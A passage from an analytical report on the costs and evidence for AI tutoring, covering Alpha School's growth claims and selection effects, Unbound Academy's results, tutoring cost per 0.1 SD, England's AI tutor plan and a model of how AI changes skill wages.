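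*Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an ongoing trial of an AI planning tool in low-income secondary schools in Bogotá, Colombia. The tool helps mathematics teachers prepare different work for pupils at different levels in the same class. This approach requires a device for each teacher but not for each pupil.

### What a free chatbot costs

Copilot was free, yet the Nigerian programme cost $48 per pupil for six weeks. De Simone and colleagues also estimate $124 for a full school year. Dividing their budget by the 657 pupils shows where the money goes:

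| Cost per pupil | Six-week pilot | Full year (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $0 | $0 |
| Writing the lesson materials | $15 | $42 |
| Computers and other equipment | $6 | $16 |
| Internet data and instructional support | $4 | $15 |
| Training teachers | $8 | $8 |
| Paying teachers and their transport | $3 | $12 |
| Benefits for pupils who took part | $7 | $25 |
| Management, publicity and travel | $5 | $5 |

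Supervision here cost about 50 cents per pupil per week, compared with the $4 a week that supervised homework might cost in an American school.

The budget leaves out electricity and counts only the wear on computers during the sessions, because the schools already had labs. A school without a lab might buy 15 computers at $250 each. If they last four years and two groups of 30 pupils use them, they cost $16 per pupil per year, the same as in the table. If the lab draws 2 kilowatts and a generator supplies the power at 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year of sessions (108 hours) would cost $3.60 per pupil. A $1,000 generator lasting five years would add about $3.30. The total is about $131 per pupil per year, with nothing spent on software.

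Having ten times as many pupils would cut the cost of lesson materials from $42 to $4 per pupil and bring the total to about $93. De Simone and colleagues also give a marginal cost of $9 for the pilot, but that figure applies only to a pupil who takes an empty seat in a session that would run anyway. In their budget, the costs that rise with the size of the programme average $27 per pupil.

Rori is much cheaper, at about $5 per student per year for the language model, the phone and the data. That figure depends on students sharing phones. A $60 phone that lasts two years costs $30 a year for one student, but only $3 a year each if ten students take turns. The figure also depends on the school already having a study period and someone to supervise it.

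Saving money on that person may be a mistake. According to VoxDev, a website on development economics, some of the largest and most consistent gains from classroom technology come from programmes that pay someone to schedule sessions, fix the equipment and keep pupils on task, though these programmes cost more. A teacher was in the room in all three trials, in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone, so none of them tested what AI could do for a class whose teacher is absent.

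The imaginary school pays a teacher $2,400 to teach 60 pupils. A programme at $93 per pupil would cost it $5,580 a year, enough to hire two more teachers. Where trained teachers are looking for work, a government would need good evidence that pupils learn more from three hours a week with a chatbot than they would from those teachers. De Simone and colleagues suggest that a future trial should include a group that teachers tutor without technology. Where a district cannot find a qualified mathematics teacher at any salary it can afford, hiring is not an option, and Rori on a shared phone at $5 a year is worth trying even though the evidence for it is early.

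## Schools that replace teachers with software and adult guides

Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, could easily afford teachers but chooses not to employ them. Its pupils learn academic subjects from software, while adults called guides keep them motivated. The company says its pupils learn more than twice as fast as other children. If that is true and the software is the reason, schools could change how they use adults' time far more than any trial so far suggests.

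### A day at Alpha

The fullest account of a school day is a father's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025). He moved his family to Texas so that his three children could attend Alpha's campus for gifted pupils in 2024–25. The children arrived at about 8:30, did a group activity and logged in to a dashboard that set each of them 8 to 12 short lessons, which they could do in any order. A typical lesson was a video followed by practice problems, and the software marked each answer at once and explained mistakes. A pupil who kept getting stuck had a video call with a remote coach, often in Brazil.

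Alpha's parent company divides the two hours into four 25-minute sessions on the main subjects and 20 more minutes mostly for mathematics, according to 2 Hour Learning's white paper *Transforming Classrooms & Unlocking Potential with AI-Powered Mastery Learning*. The father found that, with breaks, the work lasted until about noon. Guides and parents told Wired that some pupils also worked late into the night to meet their goals, according to Arshad's *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (2026).

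Pupils spend the afternoons in workshops on skills such as public speaking and running a business. One fifth-grade class bought and managed a small rental property. Each pupil also works through a personal list of tasks, which might include assembling furniture or building a paper aeroplane that flies 30 feet.

Guides set goals with pupils, encourage them and run a system of rewards. They do not plan lessons or mark homework. At the gifted campus, a pupil who finished the day's lessons earned about a dollar in school currency, and a keen one could earn two. A lesson counted only if the pupil got at least 80% of the problems right, which discouraged rushing.

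The rewards seem to have mattered a lot. The summer before his children started at Alpha, the father had them use IXL, the program that supplied most of their lessons there, and they resisted every time. Once they were at the school, they asked him to set up an internet connection in the park so they could do more. Pupils in the Tennessee trial averaged about half an hour a week on Khan Academy, while Alpha schedules ten hours a week for its lessons. 2 Hour Learning attributes 90% of the model's success to motivation and 10% to technology.

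### How much of it is AI

In 2024–25 the software included no generative AI, according to the father's review. IXL is conventional practice software, and some of the comparison classes in Tennessee used it too. Alpha's own programs chose the lessons, brought back old topics for review and checked for signs that a pupil was guessing or distracted.

Alpha introduced a new platform, TimeBack, in 2025–26. *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, a blog post by fivetwelvethirteen, a Colorado mathematics teacher, quotes a description of TimeBack as a project costing more than $100 million and notes that it uses generative AI throughout. According to Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Alpha's co-founder MacKenzie Price said the AI provides "personalized lesson plans and assessments, not chatbots". TimeBack is therefore closer to practice software with AI-written material than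 to a tutor that pupils talk to, such as Khanmigo.

Leaving out the chatbot makes it harder for pupils to get AI to do their work. In *The Alpha School Debate*, Wexler quotes Price calling chatbots in education "cheatbots". But AI-written lessons can contain mistakes that no teacher is there to catch. Arshad reports that former employees told 404 Media the AI produced faulty lesson plans, which sometimes did "more harm than good", according to internal documents.

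The new platform has not obviously raised test scores. The Colorado teacher averaged Alpha's published figures across grades and found that pupils improved at about 2.5 times the normal rate in mathematics and 2.8 times in reading, compared with an overall figure of 2.6 the year before. The comparison is rough because grades differ in size and Alpha had taken in many new pupils. An Alpha parent replied that TimeBack was clearly better than the old system but still had bugs. Even so, if generative AI were the main reason for Alpha's results, the rate of improvement should have risen noticeably when the school began to use it.

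### Why a school without teachers is expensive

Meyer reports in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* that most Alpha campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year, but the one in Brownsville, a poor city in Texas, charges $10,000. Krudy and Miller counted 46 schools in November 2026. Arshad reports that the New York Times put the total at about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses.

Alpha costs this much mainly because it replaced the teacher's explanations with software but then paid for more adult time. The father reported one guide for every five pupils, and salaries of $60,000 for an associate guide, $100,000 for a full guide and $150,000 for a head guide. He expected Unbound Academy, a free online school that uses the same model, to have one adult for every 20 pupils. The table also includes the $60,000 teacher with 20 pupils from the cost disease example, and assumes that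 Unbound pays its staff the same.

| | Pupils per adult | Salary | Salary cost per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 20 | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Associate guide at Alpha | 5 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Full guide at Alpha | 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Adult at Unbound | 20 | $60,000 | $3,000 |

Small campuses raise the cost per pupil. Campuses average 30 pupils, so a building and a manager that together cost $300,000 a year would add $10,000 per pupil. The software is also expensive per pupil while so few use it. If TimeBack cost $100 million and lasts five years, it costs about $13,000 a year for each of 1,500 pupils. Alpha's goal is a million pupils, according to Jacobs in *Is Alpha's AI-powered model the future of learning?* With that many, the software would cost $20 per pupil a year.

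Fees are only a rough guide to these costs. The father thought $40,000 was almost certainly too little to cover them. Joe Liemandt, a software billionaire and Alpha's principal, has committed $1 billion to expanding the model, according to Live in the Future's *AI-powered private school (Austin, TX) claiming 2-hour academics* (2026).

Growth would spread the cost of the software over more pupils, but the cost of guides per pupil falls only if each guide looks after more pupils. That might weaken the results. According to the father, children who used the software at home for about two hours a day, without guides or school rewards, progressed at about the normal rate. This is respectable for two hours' work, but far below what Alpha reports for its own campuses.

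### How Alpha calculates 2.6 times

Alpha measures growth with MAP, the test that the Tennessee trial also used. Pupils take MAP in autumn, winter and spring. In the white paper's example, a fifth grader at the 50th percentile in mathematics normally gains 4 points in a year, so a pupil who gains 8 has learned "2x".

The white paper, which covers 2023–24, gives 2.6 as the figure for the top two-thirds of pupils and says that the average pupil learned at least twice as fast. A later brochure, Alpha School's *Fall 2025 Academic Talk* (2025), gives 2.6 as the average for all pupils. Growth may have improved in between, but the brochure does not show whether it did.

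A bigger problem is that the multiple depends heavily on the normal gain it is divided by. Suppose two pupils each gain 4 points more than is normal for their grade. If the normal gain is 4 points, the first has learned "2x". If it is 2 points, the second has learned "3x", although both gained the same amount extra. Normal growth is small in the upper grades, so the multiples there are large. Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* reports that eleventh graders gained 10 points in mathematics between autumn and winter against a norm of 2, or "5x". The norm for reading in that grade is zero or below, so a multiple would be meaningless.

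The multiple also doesn't account for how much growth varies between students. According to Live in the Future, Alpha parent Peter Naimoli pointed out that in some high school grades the median gain is 0.85 points and the standard deviation is about 6. A student who gains 9 points has learned "10.6x" by this measure, though that gain is only about 1.4 standard deviations above the median. If gains follow a bell curve, about 9% of students nationally would gain that much, and about 44% would learn at least "2x".

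Alpha's claim is more useful when expressed in standard deviations (SD) of test scores. An American school year adds roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD to broad skills, so doubling a pupil's growth would add another 0.2 to 0.3 SD, and 2.6 times normal growth would add about 0.3 to 0.5 SD beyond a normal year's growth. These gains would be larger than the 0.15 to 0.2 SD from large tutoring programmes, and they are quite believable for a school with ten hours of individual practice a week and an adult for every five pupils.

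Many pupils fall short of the advertised rate. The New York Times reviewed Alpha's internal data in October 2026 and found that only 42% doubled normal growth in both mathematics and reading. About a fifth of pupils had started at or below the national median in mathematics, and only 37% of those doubled normal growth in that subject by winter, according to the newspaper as quoted in *The future of education isn’t here* (Riley, 2026). These figures contradict the marketing, but they do not show that pupils learn slowly, since a pupil who misses the target may still have grown at 1.5 times the normal rate. The Colorado teacher's own class, at an ordinary public school, recently grew at that rate.

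### Selection effects

A school can get high scores by teaching well or by admitting children who would do well anywhere. Alpha's fees alone exclude most families. According to Meyer, applicants must also have an interview, complete a trial visit of up to five hours for kindergartners and at least a full day for older children, and never have been suspended or expelled for bad behaviour. Price says she looks for children who are "coachable", and a child who is not keen can privately ask the admissions director to reject the application.

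Alpha replies that selection might explain why its pupils score highly but not why they improve so fast. MAP results include a conditional growth percentile, which compares each pupil's gain with the gains of students across the country who had the same starting score. Alpha's weakest result was in fourth-grade mathematics, where the typical pupil still made a larger gain than 65% of these students. In several other grades the figure was above 95%. The Alpha parent who replied to the Colorado teacher said their daughter scored 213 in the autumn and 230 in the winter, a gain of 17 points, while the average child starting at 213 gained 7.

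This is a much better comparison than the multiple, and it rules out the simplest version of the objection. But children with the same score can differ in other ways that affect how fast they learn. A child who badly wants to attend, and whose parents will pay $40,000 and check a progress dashboard every day, would probably improve faster than average at another school too.

Starting scores are also imprecise. Suppose two children both score 213, one at a school where most pupils score about 225 and the other at a school where most score about 200. The first child is more likely to have had a bad day, and the second a good one. On the next test, the first child's score will tend to rise and the second's to fall, even if they learn the same amount. Alpha's pupils mostly resemble the first child, so comparing them with all pupils with the same starting score makes the school look more effective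 than it is.

Pupils who leave can also distort the results, because growth can't be measured for a child who leaves before the winter test. The white paper says pupils in Brownsville learned 2.1 times as fast as normal, which Alpha offers as proof that the model works for poorer children. A former parent there says most of the original group did not stay, according to Live in the Future.

Selection is unlikely to explain all of the growth at Alpha. The 74's *Microschool students keep pace academically on national test, new data shows* (2026) reports that just over half of pupils at microschools, which are very small and mostly private schools, beat expected growth in reading, and 47% did so in mathematics. So pupils whose families choose a small alternative school do not necessarily grow fast, though few of these schools select as heavily as Alpha. Several of Alpha's critics, including Naimoli,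 the Colorado teacher and Piper (2026), in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, also think its pupils learn faster. They are probably right, but Alpha has not let independent researchers analyse its data, and nobody can say how much of the growth the school causes.

MAP also doesn't test much of what schools teach. It has no essays. Wexler found little evidence of how much history Alpha's pupils learn or whether they read whole books. The father thought Alpha's writing program was poor and that his children had no real advantage in writing over children at ordinary schools.

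### Unbound Academy

A free school that cannot choose its pupils would be a better test of the model. Alpha's founders have tried to open such schools as charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. Officials in several states turned them down, and some called the model "untested" (Churchill, 2026, *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid*). Arizona approved one, Unbound Academy, which opened in autumn 2025. It teaches grades 4 to 8 online and accepts all eligible applicants without asking for test scores.

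Its first results were poor. Meyer found them in slides that the school had prepared for its board:

| Share of pupils proficient on Arizona's tests | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Level the school expected pupils to start from | 34% | 40% |
| First-year target | 60% | 65% |
| Result, 2025–26 | 10% | 28% |
| Arizona average | 34% | 42% |

Focal News' *Arizona Test Scores Inch Up, But Math Recovery Still Lags Behind Reading* (2026) reports a statewide pass rate of 33% in mathematics, from the official results the state released in November 2026. This rate is within a point of the average Meyer gives. English results rose slightly and mathematics stayed level, so an unusually hard test does not explain Unbound's scores.

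Unbound's results make it very hard to believe that the software will bring any group of children close to the top of the country within a year. They are much weaker evidence about how fast its pupils learned, because the starting levels in the table were forecasts made before anyone had enrolled. A 10% pass rate in mathematics would be progress if only 3% of its pupils could have passed when they arrived, but a steep decline if 34% could have. A new online school may well attract children who were doing badly elsewhere. Growth on MAP would help to show how fast the pupils learned, and it could be compared with Unbound Academy's promise to parents that children would progress twice as fast as in a traditional classroom.

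Unbound also lacks much of what might make Alpha work. Its pupils are at home, with no guide or classmates in the room, and each adult has about four times as many pupils as at Alpha. The school was in its first year, and TimeBack was also new. A bad result under these conditions could mean that Alpha's success depends on selection, on having enough adults in the room, or on both. The distinction matters for a public school, which cannot select its pupils but could put an adult in the room.

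### The Texas pilots and a fairer test

Public schools in Texas are trying Alpha's software in ordinary classrooms. The state's education board rejected Alpha's charter application by 10 votes to 3, but the state education agency then helped the company approach at least ten districts. Houston, Aldine and Fort Davis started pilots, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Education Agency Helped Alpha School Pitch Its AI Tool* (2026). The agency says it has no formal partnership with Alpha and left the decision to districts.

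News from the pilots so far covers how pupils spend their time, not their test scores. The superintendent in Houston, where two schools are using the software, told the New York Times that pupils spent longer on it than planned and had less time for other activities. He still wants AI to be among the tools his schools use. Churchill (2026), in *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool*, found at least two charter schools that used Alpha's program and scored far below what its leaders had projected. Like Unbound's results, the schools' pass rates do not show how much pupils improved.

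Alpha could settle most of the argument by inviting more families to apply for free places at its campuses than it can admit, then choosing among them by lottery, which would remove the effect of selection. Researchers would follow all the winners and losers for at least a year, including winners who turned the place down or left early, and compare their scores on a test unconnected to the software or the rewards.

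Such a trial would not need to be very large if Alpha's claims are roughly right. Doubling normal growth would add at least 0.2 SD a year. If starting scores account for half of the variation in final scores, a trial of about 400 pupils, split evenly between the two groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The lottery would show whether the whole package works but not which part matters. To find that out, a district could randomly assign pupils to three groups. The first would have TimeBack with guides and rewards, the second would have the same guides and rewards with ordinary practice software, and the third would have adults who teach, each with as many pupils as a guide has. More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina already use Alpha's platform, according to Arshad, so there are enough pupils for both trials.

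## What a learning gain costs with and without AI, and what it is worth

The cost per 0.1 SD is one way to compare programmes that differ in price and in how much pupils learn. It is the yearly cost per pupil divided by the gain in SD, times 0.1. In Tennessee, a licence for Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year, and assignment to it raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, so a gain of 0.1 SD cost about $25 (15 / 0.06 × 0.1).

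### Tutoring at current prices

The best recent figures for human tutoring come from a large post-pandemic trial by the University of Chicago Education Lab and MDRC. Bhatt, Chau and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* that standard high-dosage tutoring cost about $2,000 per student in 2023–24 and raised participants' scores by 0.055 SD. A cheaper version cost about $1,200 and raised them by 0.085 SD. In the cheaper version, each tutor usually had six to eight students instead of three or four, and at most sites students spent some of the time on practice software.

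These are effects on participants. For Khan Academy, the effect on participants over the two years in Tennessee is about 0.09 SD, which lowers the cost of a 0.1 SD gain from $25 to $17. The table also includes the Saga Education programme in which students alternated between a tutor and software.

| | Cost per student per year | Effect on participants | Cost per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, licence only | $15 | 0.09 SD | $17 |
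| Saga, alternating tutor and software | $2,600 | 0.23 SD | $1,100 |
| Cheaper tutoring, 2023–24 | $1,200 | 0.085 SD | $1,400 |
| Standard tutoring, 2023–24 | $2,000 | 0.055 SD | $3,600 |

On these figures, the same gain costs 65 to 210 times as much with tutoring as with the licence. The range is wide mainly because the gains from tutoring vary. If the $2,000 programmes had produced the 0.3 SD that older reviews report, 0.1 SD would have cost $667. But students in 2023–24 received only 631 to 2,287 minutes of tutoring, depending on the site, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 in Saga's earlier trials. Schools told the researchers that there were too many other demands on the school day. *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works*, from the SCALE Initiative, a research group at Stanford, reports that students in one New Mexico district who received more than 2,000 minutes gained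 about 3.5 months of learning. The average across the trial was one to two months.

The cheaper version's larger gain could easily be due to chance, and one of its six sites used software with no tutor. SCALE Initiative attributes the $1,200 price to virtual tutoring, but the other five sites had tutors in the room and saved money by giving each tutor more students.

Some human tutoring is cheaper still. SCALE Initiative's *Can Lighter-Touch Tutoring Programs Benefit Kids Too?* describes Chapter One, in which part-time tutors give young children 5- to 10-minute lessons without taking them out of class. It costs about $416 per student per year, so it would need a gain of only 0.03 SD to be as cost-effective as the cheaper tutoring in the table.

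The figure for Khan Academy is also less certain than it looks, because the cost is divided by a small gain, and a small error in that gain changes the result a lot. The effect of assignment was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second, so the same licence in the same schools cost $75 per 0.1 SD one year and $18 the next. The 95% interval for the two years together runs from just below zero, where the licence produces no gain, to 0.13 SD, where 0.1 SD costs less than $12.

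### What the licence price leaves out

A district without remedial sessions like Hamilton County's would also have to pay for supervision. At $40 an hour, supervising half an hour of practice on each of 180 school days costs $3,600 a year. That is $144 per pupil for a group of 25, or $600 for a group of six, about the size used in Tennessee. A $300 laptop that lasts four years adds $75 a year if pupils use it only for this practice.

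| What the district has to buy | Cost per pupil per year | Cost per 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | $15 | $17 |
| Licence and laptop | $90 | $100 |
| Licence, laptop and one adult for 25 pupils | $234 | $260 |
| Licence, laptop and one adult for 6 pupils | $690 | $770 |

With everything included and groups of six, Khan Academy costs about two-thirds as much per 0.1 SD as Saga's alternating programme, so most of its cost advantage is gone. The remaining advantage depends largely on how many pupils one adult can supervise, and the Tennessee trial did not test groups of 25. A $300 training day for a teacher with 25 pupils would add $12 per pupil in the first year.

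These totals may be too pessimistic. The 0.09 SD is the gain over ordinary remedial sessions, which had the same staff and often used other software. A district without remedial sessions might gain more from starting them, because its pupils would get extra teaching time as well as the software.

It is also unclear how much of the $15 a district needs to spend on an AI tutor, because practice software may do as well without one. Pupils in a trial of one such program, Maths-Whizz, in 63 English primary schools used it for 32 minutes a week, about as long as the Tennessee pupils spent on Khan Academy. They made one month's additional progress, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, and pupils eligible for free school meals made two months'. Nobody has shown that pupils learn more when practice software includes an AI tutor, so a district choosing between the two kinds has reason to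 check how much the tutor adds to the price.

A school cannot multiply a small, cheap gain by buying more licences, because a second licence gives a pupil nothing new. The pupil would have to practise more. At the Tennessee rate of about 0.007 SD per hour, a gain of 0.3 SD would take about 43 hours, and pupils there averaged 10.8 hours in the better year. Longer practice would also take time from other lessons, and each extra hour may add less than the one before, as it did in the Russian trial of practice software.

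Another measure, which Accelerate developed from 14 trials of tutoring, shows the problem most clearly. K-12 Dive describes it as the extra months of learning from spending $1,000 per student. If 0.06 SD is worth about one month, as Bhatt and colleagues' conversion implies, a $15 licence that produces this gain provides 67 extra months per $1,000. No student will learn five and a half extra years of mathematics in a year, however much the school spends on licences. The calculation is a good argument for spending the first $15 per student on software, but it doesn't help a school decide how to spend the other $985.

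### What sets the price of an AI tutor

The language model is probably a small part of the $15 licence price. Tennessee pupils still in the programme had about 2.6 chats a week with Khanmigo, or 94 over a 36-week school year. In the first British trial of LearnLM, the model cost less than half a penny per chat. At that rate, 94 chats would cost less than 50p (about 60 cents), or around 4% of the licence price. This is only a rough estimate because the two products differ.

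That share would grow if pupils used the tutor as its designers hope. With ten times as many chats, the model would cost about $6 per pupil, or 40% of the licence price. A company that charges a flat price makes more money from pupils who ignore its tutor than from pupils who use it. If the company charges by use, the school takes on the risk that heavy use will raise its bill. EdSurge's *Assignments, Invoices, and the AI Fix* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses what happens to a district's budget when the bill grows with every use.

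Voice makes each conversation more expensive, because the software must turn the pupil's speech into text and the reply back into speech. Using a second model to check every message for signs of distress or unsuitable content could roughly double the cost of running models. Both are still cheap compared with paying people. If a tutor had to approve the messages, those 94 chats would cost £81 per pupil at the British trial's 86p per chat.

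The company also has to pay for engineers, teacher training, technical support, data protection and the staff who sell to school districts one contract at a time. These costs depend much more on the number of customers than on the number of chats. Khan Academy can spread them over many schools, and as a charity it can use donations to keep its price down. A new company with 20 schools may have to charge much more for a similar product.

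The prices of other AI tools are hard to compare with Khanmigo's because they cover different things. For example, Rori's $5 per pupil includes part of the cost of a phone, while Tutor CoPilot's $20 is per tutor.

There is little evidence on whether the prices schools pay for AI tutoring are falling. Oreopoulos and Low think Khanmigo's price may fall as models get cheaper, but companies could instead spend the savings on voice, longer conversations or better models. A lower price would hardly matter to a district that has to pay for supervision. If the $15 licence became free, the cost in the last row of the table above would fall by 2%.

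### England's plan for disadvantaged pupils

England has the largest public plan to use AI tutors in place of tutoring that families cannot afford. In January 2026 the government announced in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* that schools would have the tools by the end of 2027. It cited evidence that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by around five months and said it wanted AI to reach a similar quality. Ministers say the tools will complement in-person teaching, not replace it.

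In April the government offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop AI tutoring tools for English, mathematics, science and modern languages, according to *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. It also promised national benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model is accurate and safe for pupils. The government's programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, says that a model must meet minimum standards before schools try it, but that schools will not yet be able to use the benchmarks to choose a product.

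In January, the figure of 450,000 pupils covered those on free school meals in Years 9 to 11. By April the plan included only Years 9 and 10, but the government still said 450,000 a year. If the three year groups are about the same size, two of them contain about 300,000 such pupils.

The eight contracts were worth £2.88 million in total, according to Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Google won one but dropped out within weeks, and the consultancy PA Consulting replaced it, according to Kenney's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (2026). The government said only that it could not offer one supplier better terms than the others. The remaining companies include Eedi, the voice company ElevenLabs and Pearson, which is working with Anthropic. Pupils will get the tools free, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies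 selected as AI tutoring development partners*.

The contracts pay for design and testing, and the government has not said what a national service would cost. At £12 per pupil, close to Khanmigo's price, licences for 450,000 pupils would cost £5.4 million a year. Human tutoring for the same pupils would cost £405 million at £900 each, roughly the price of the cheaper American version.

Whether the cheap version works will depend on where pupils use it. Susan Acland-Hood, the top official at the Department for Education, told a parliamentary committee that the tools were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". That avoids the cost of supervision, but pupils in Tennessee practised because they were supervised. The Tutors' Association, which represents human tutors and so has an interest, objects that there may be no educator present when a child uses the tools. The programme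 page also mentions classroom use, so the plan may still change.

Acland-Hood also said the government would drop the idea if it did not work. Evidence on whether it works may be slow to arrive. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces a six-week trial of Google Gemini's Guided Learning for Year 9 mathematics homework in up to 51 schools, ending with a test in class. It is due in spring or summer 2027, only months before the tools should be available nationally. Companies' own claims will not replace this evidence, since a separate government-backed pilot found that most claims about educational technology were "impossible to substantiate", according to Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*.

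Nobody can yet calculate what a gain of 0.1 SD costs with Skye, a spoken AI mathematics tutor already on sale to British schools, whatever a school pays for it, because its effect on attainment has not been measured. Its vendor reasonably argues in Third Space Learning's *What Is The Current Evidence Into AI Tutoring* that human tutoring loses quality as it grows, and that AI cannot reach enough pupils if a person has to approve every message. As evidence that Skye works, the company cites an outside evaluation of 9,320 sessions, in which pupils' accuracy rose from 34% on questions at the start of a session to 92% at the end. But the evaluation had no comparison group, and pupils answered the final questions just after Skye had taught them the topic. The evaluators say that the rise in accuracy does not measure Skye's effect on attainment.

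### A class of 20 and a class of 25

AI tutoring can make learning cheaper and still raise a school's spending. Suppose a school has 100 pupils and employs five teachers at $100,000 each, including benefits, which comes to $5,000 per pupil. If it buys every pupil a $15 licence and keeps all five teachers, spending rises to $5,015 per pupil.

Pupils may still learn more for each dollar. If they normally gain 0.25 SD in a year, each 0.1 SD costs $2,000 in teachers' pay. If the software raises the gain to 0.31 SD, each 0.1 SD costs about $1,600. That would be almost a fifth less, but the school's total spending would rise by 0.3%, and a finance director looking for savings would see only that increase.

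To spend less, the school would have to manage with four teachers and 25 pupils per class, which would lower the cost of teachers to $4,000 per pupil. But pupils might learn less in larger classes. Project STAR, the best-known experiment on class size, randomly assigned about 11,600 young children in Tennessee in the late 1980s to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. Children in the small classes scored about 0.2 SD higher. If the effect is the same for each extra pupil, going from 20 to 25 would lower scores by about 0.13 SD. But Caroline Hoxby's 2000 study of Connecticut primary schools, which used natural variation in the number of children of each age, found no effect of class size.

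| | Spending per pupil | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pupils, no AI | $5,000 | None |
| 20 pupils with AI | $5,015 | Gain of 0.06 SD |
| 25 pupils with AI, if class size matters as in STAR | $4,015 | Loss of 0.07 SD |
| 25 pupils with AI, if class size does not matter | $4,015 | Gain of 0.06 SD |

So the software would make up for about half of the loss that STAR implies. The school could make up for the rest by spending its savings on human tutoring. After paying for the licences, it would have $98,500 left, enough to give 82 of its 100 pupils the $1,200 version. A gain of 0.085 SD for each of them would raise the average across all 100 by 0.07 SD and return learning to its original level, but the school would have saved almost nothing.

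STAR is an imperfect guide here. Its pupils were in kindergarten to third grade, and larger classes may do less harm to teenagers. Most of the benefit also appeared in a child's first year in a small class, so the loss from larger classes may not recur every year. The gain from AI is just as uncertain in this setting, because it was measured among struggling pupils in small remedial groups. Before cutting a teaching post, a school would need to know how a class of 25 with an AI tutor compares with a class of 20 without one, and no trial has tested this.

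### Universities

Teaching accounts for less than a third of what American universities spend. The rest goes to research, student services, administration and other expenses. If AI halved the cost of teaching, a typical university would save at most about 15% of its spending.

Lower costs might not lead to lower fees either. Universities could already teach cheaply online before language models, with mixed effects on fees. In 2014, Georgia Tech launched an online master's degree in computer science for about $7,000, when students from outside the state paid around $45,000 for the campus version. The online programme grew to thousands of students, but Goodman, Melkers and Pallais found in 2019 that it mostly attracted people who would not otherwise have taken such a degree, so the campus programme had little reason to cut its price. Many other universities charged as much for online degrees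 as for campus ones. Students pay partly for the name on the degree, which stays just as scarce when teaching gets cheaper.

### What a gain is worth if wages change

Whether a cheap learning gain is worth buying depends on its value to the pupil, which includes higher pay later. If a lasting gain of 0.1 SD at age 12 raises later earnings by 1%, a common rough estimate, someone who would otherwise earn $50,000 a year from age 22 to 62 would earn an extra $500 a year. Discounted at 3% a year, that extra income is worth about $8,600 at age 12.

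Even standard tutoring, at $3,600 per 0.1 SD, looks worthwhile on that basis. But if AI cuts the value of the skill by 30%, the gain is worth about $6,000. If half of the gain also fades before the pupil starts work, it is worth about $3,000, and the tutoring costs more than it returns in pay. Practice software still pays for itself easily, even with supervision. Falling wages reduce the value of a gain equally however the pupil learned it, so the cheaper programme stays cheaper, but they affect whether the expensive one is worth buying and which skills schools should spend time on.

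*Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a planner who divides pupils' time between skill A, such as routine programming, and skill B, such as negotiation. AI makes skill A easier to teach but also lowers the wage for it by doing the same work. A naive planner considers only the effect on teaching and values both skills at today's wages, while an informed planner uses the wages pupils will earn.

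Suppose there are ten hours to divide, and the amount learned in each skill grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the last. If the skills are equally easy to teach and pay the same, both planners give each skill five hours. Now AI makes teaching A 20% more productive and lowers its wage by 30%. The best ratio of time on A to time on B is the square of (productivity of teaching A × relative wage for A):

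- The naive planner uses the old wage, so the ratio is 1.2² = 1.44, and A gets 5.9 hours.
- The informed planner uses the new wage, so the ratio is (1.2 × 0.7)² = 0.71, and A gets 4.1 hours.

Peterson calls the gap between the two plans, as a share of total time, the skill mismatch, which is 18% here. His main result is that the mismatch keeps growing as AI spreads, because the naive planner keeps increasing the time spent on A while the informed planner keeps reducing it.

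The result depends on several assumptions. Some are mostly technical, for instance that extra teaching time has diminishing returns, that both skills always get some time and that wages stay above zero. Three matter more:

- AI helps with teaching A more than with teaching B.
- AI lowers the wage for A and does not lower the wage for B.
- The fall in A's wage outweighs the improvement in teaching it, so an informed planner would spend less time on A.

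Much of the result depends on the last assumption. If A's wage in the example fell by only 10%, the informed planner would give A 5.4 hours, more than before AI. The naive planner would also increase A's hours, but by too much, to 5.9. So the wage assumption is enough to show that naive planners spend too much time on A, but the stronger assumption is needed to show that schools should teach less of A than they do now.

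Peterson supports the link between easy teaching and falling wages with a small survey. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help teach various skills, and he compared their ratings with a language model's ranking of how far AI could replace each skill at work over the next five to ten years. The two were moderately correlated (0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1) across 90 skills. Peterson calls this only suggestive. Each educator rated eight skills, so each skill received fewer than two ratings on average, and neither the ratings nor the ranking measured actual learning or earnings.

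He also extends the model to persistence and other qualities that schools rarely test. If pupils develop persistence by struggling with hard problems, and AI removes some of the struggle, a school that considers only test scores will adopt too much AI. The educators rated AI as less helpful for teaching such qualities. In another extension, AI replaces people of middling skill but not beginners or experts. A school could then do harm by taking pupils from basic programming to a middling level, where AI competes with them most directly. It would do better to stop at the basics or go much further.

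That extension usefully corrects the simple version of the model, which treats A as a single skill with a single wage. Arithmetic and reading are easy to practise with software, and computers have long done arithmetic better than people, but pupils who lack these skills can't learn much else or tell when an AI's answer is wrong. The skills' value therefore depends on more than what employers pay for them directly. The model is more worrying for vocational courses, such as the Python course in Taipei. The value of the gain from adaptive practice there depends on what employers will pay for beginners' Python when those students look for work, which the exam could not measure.

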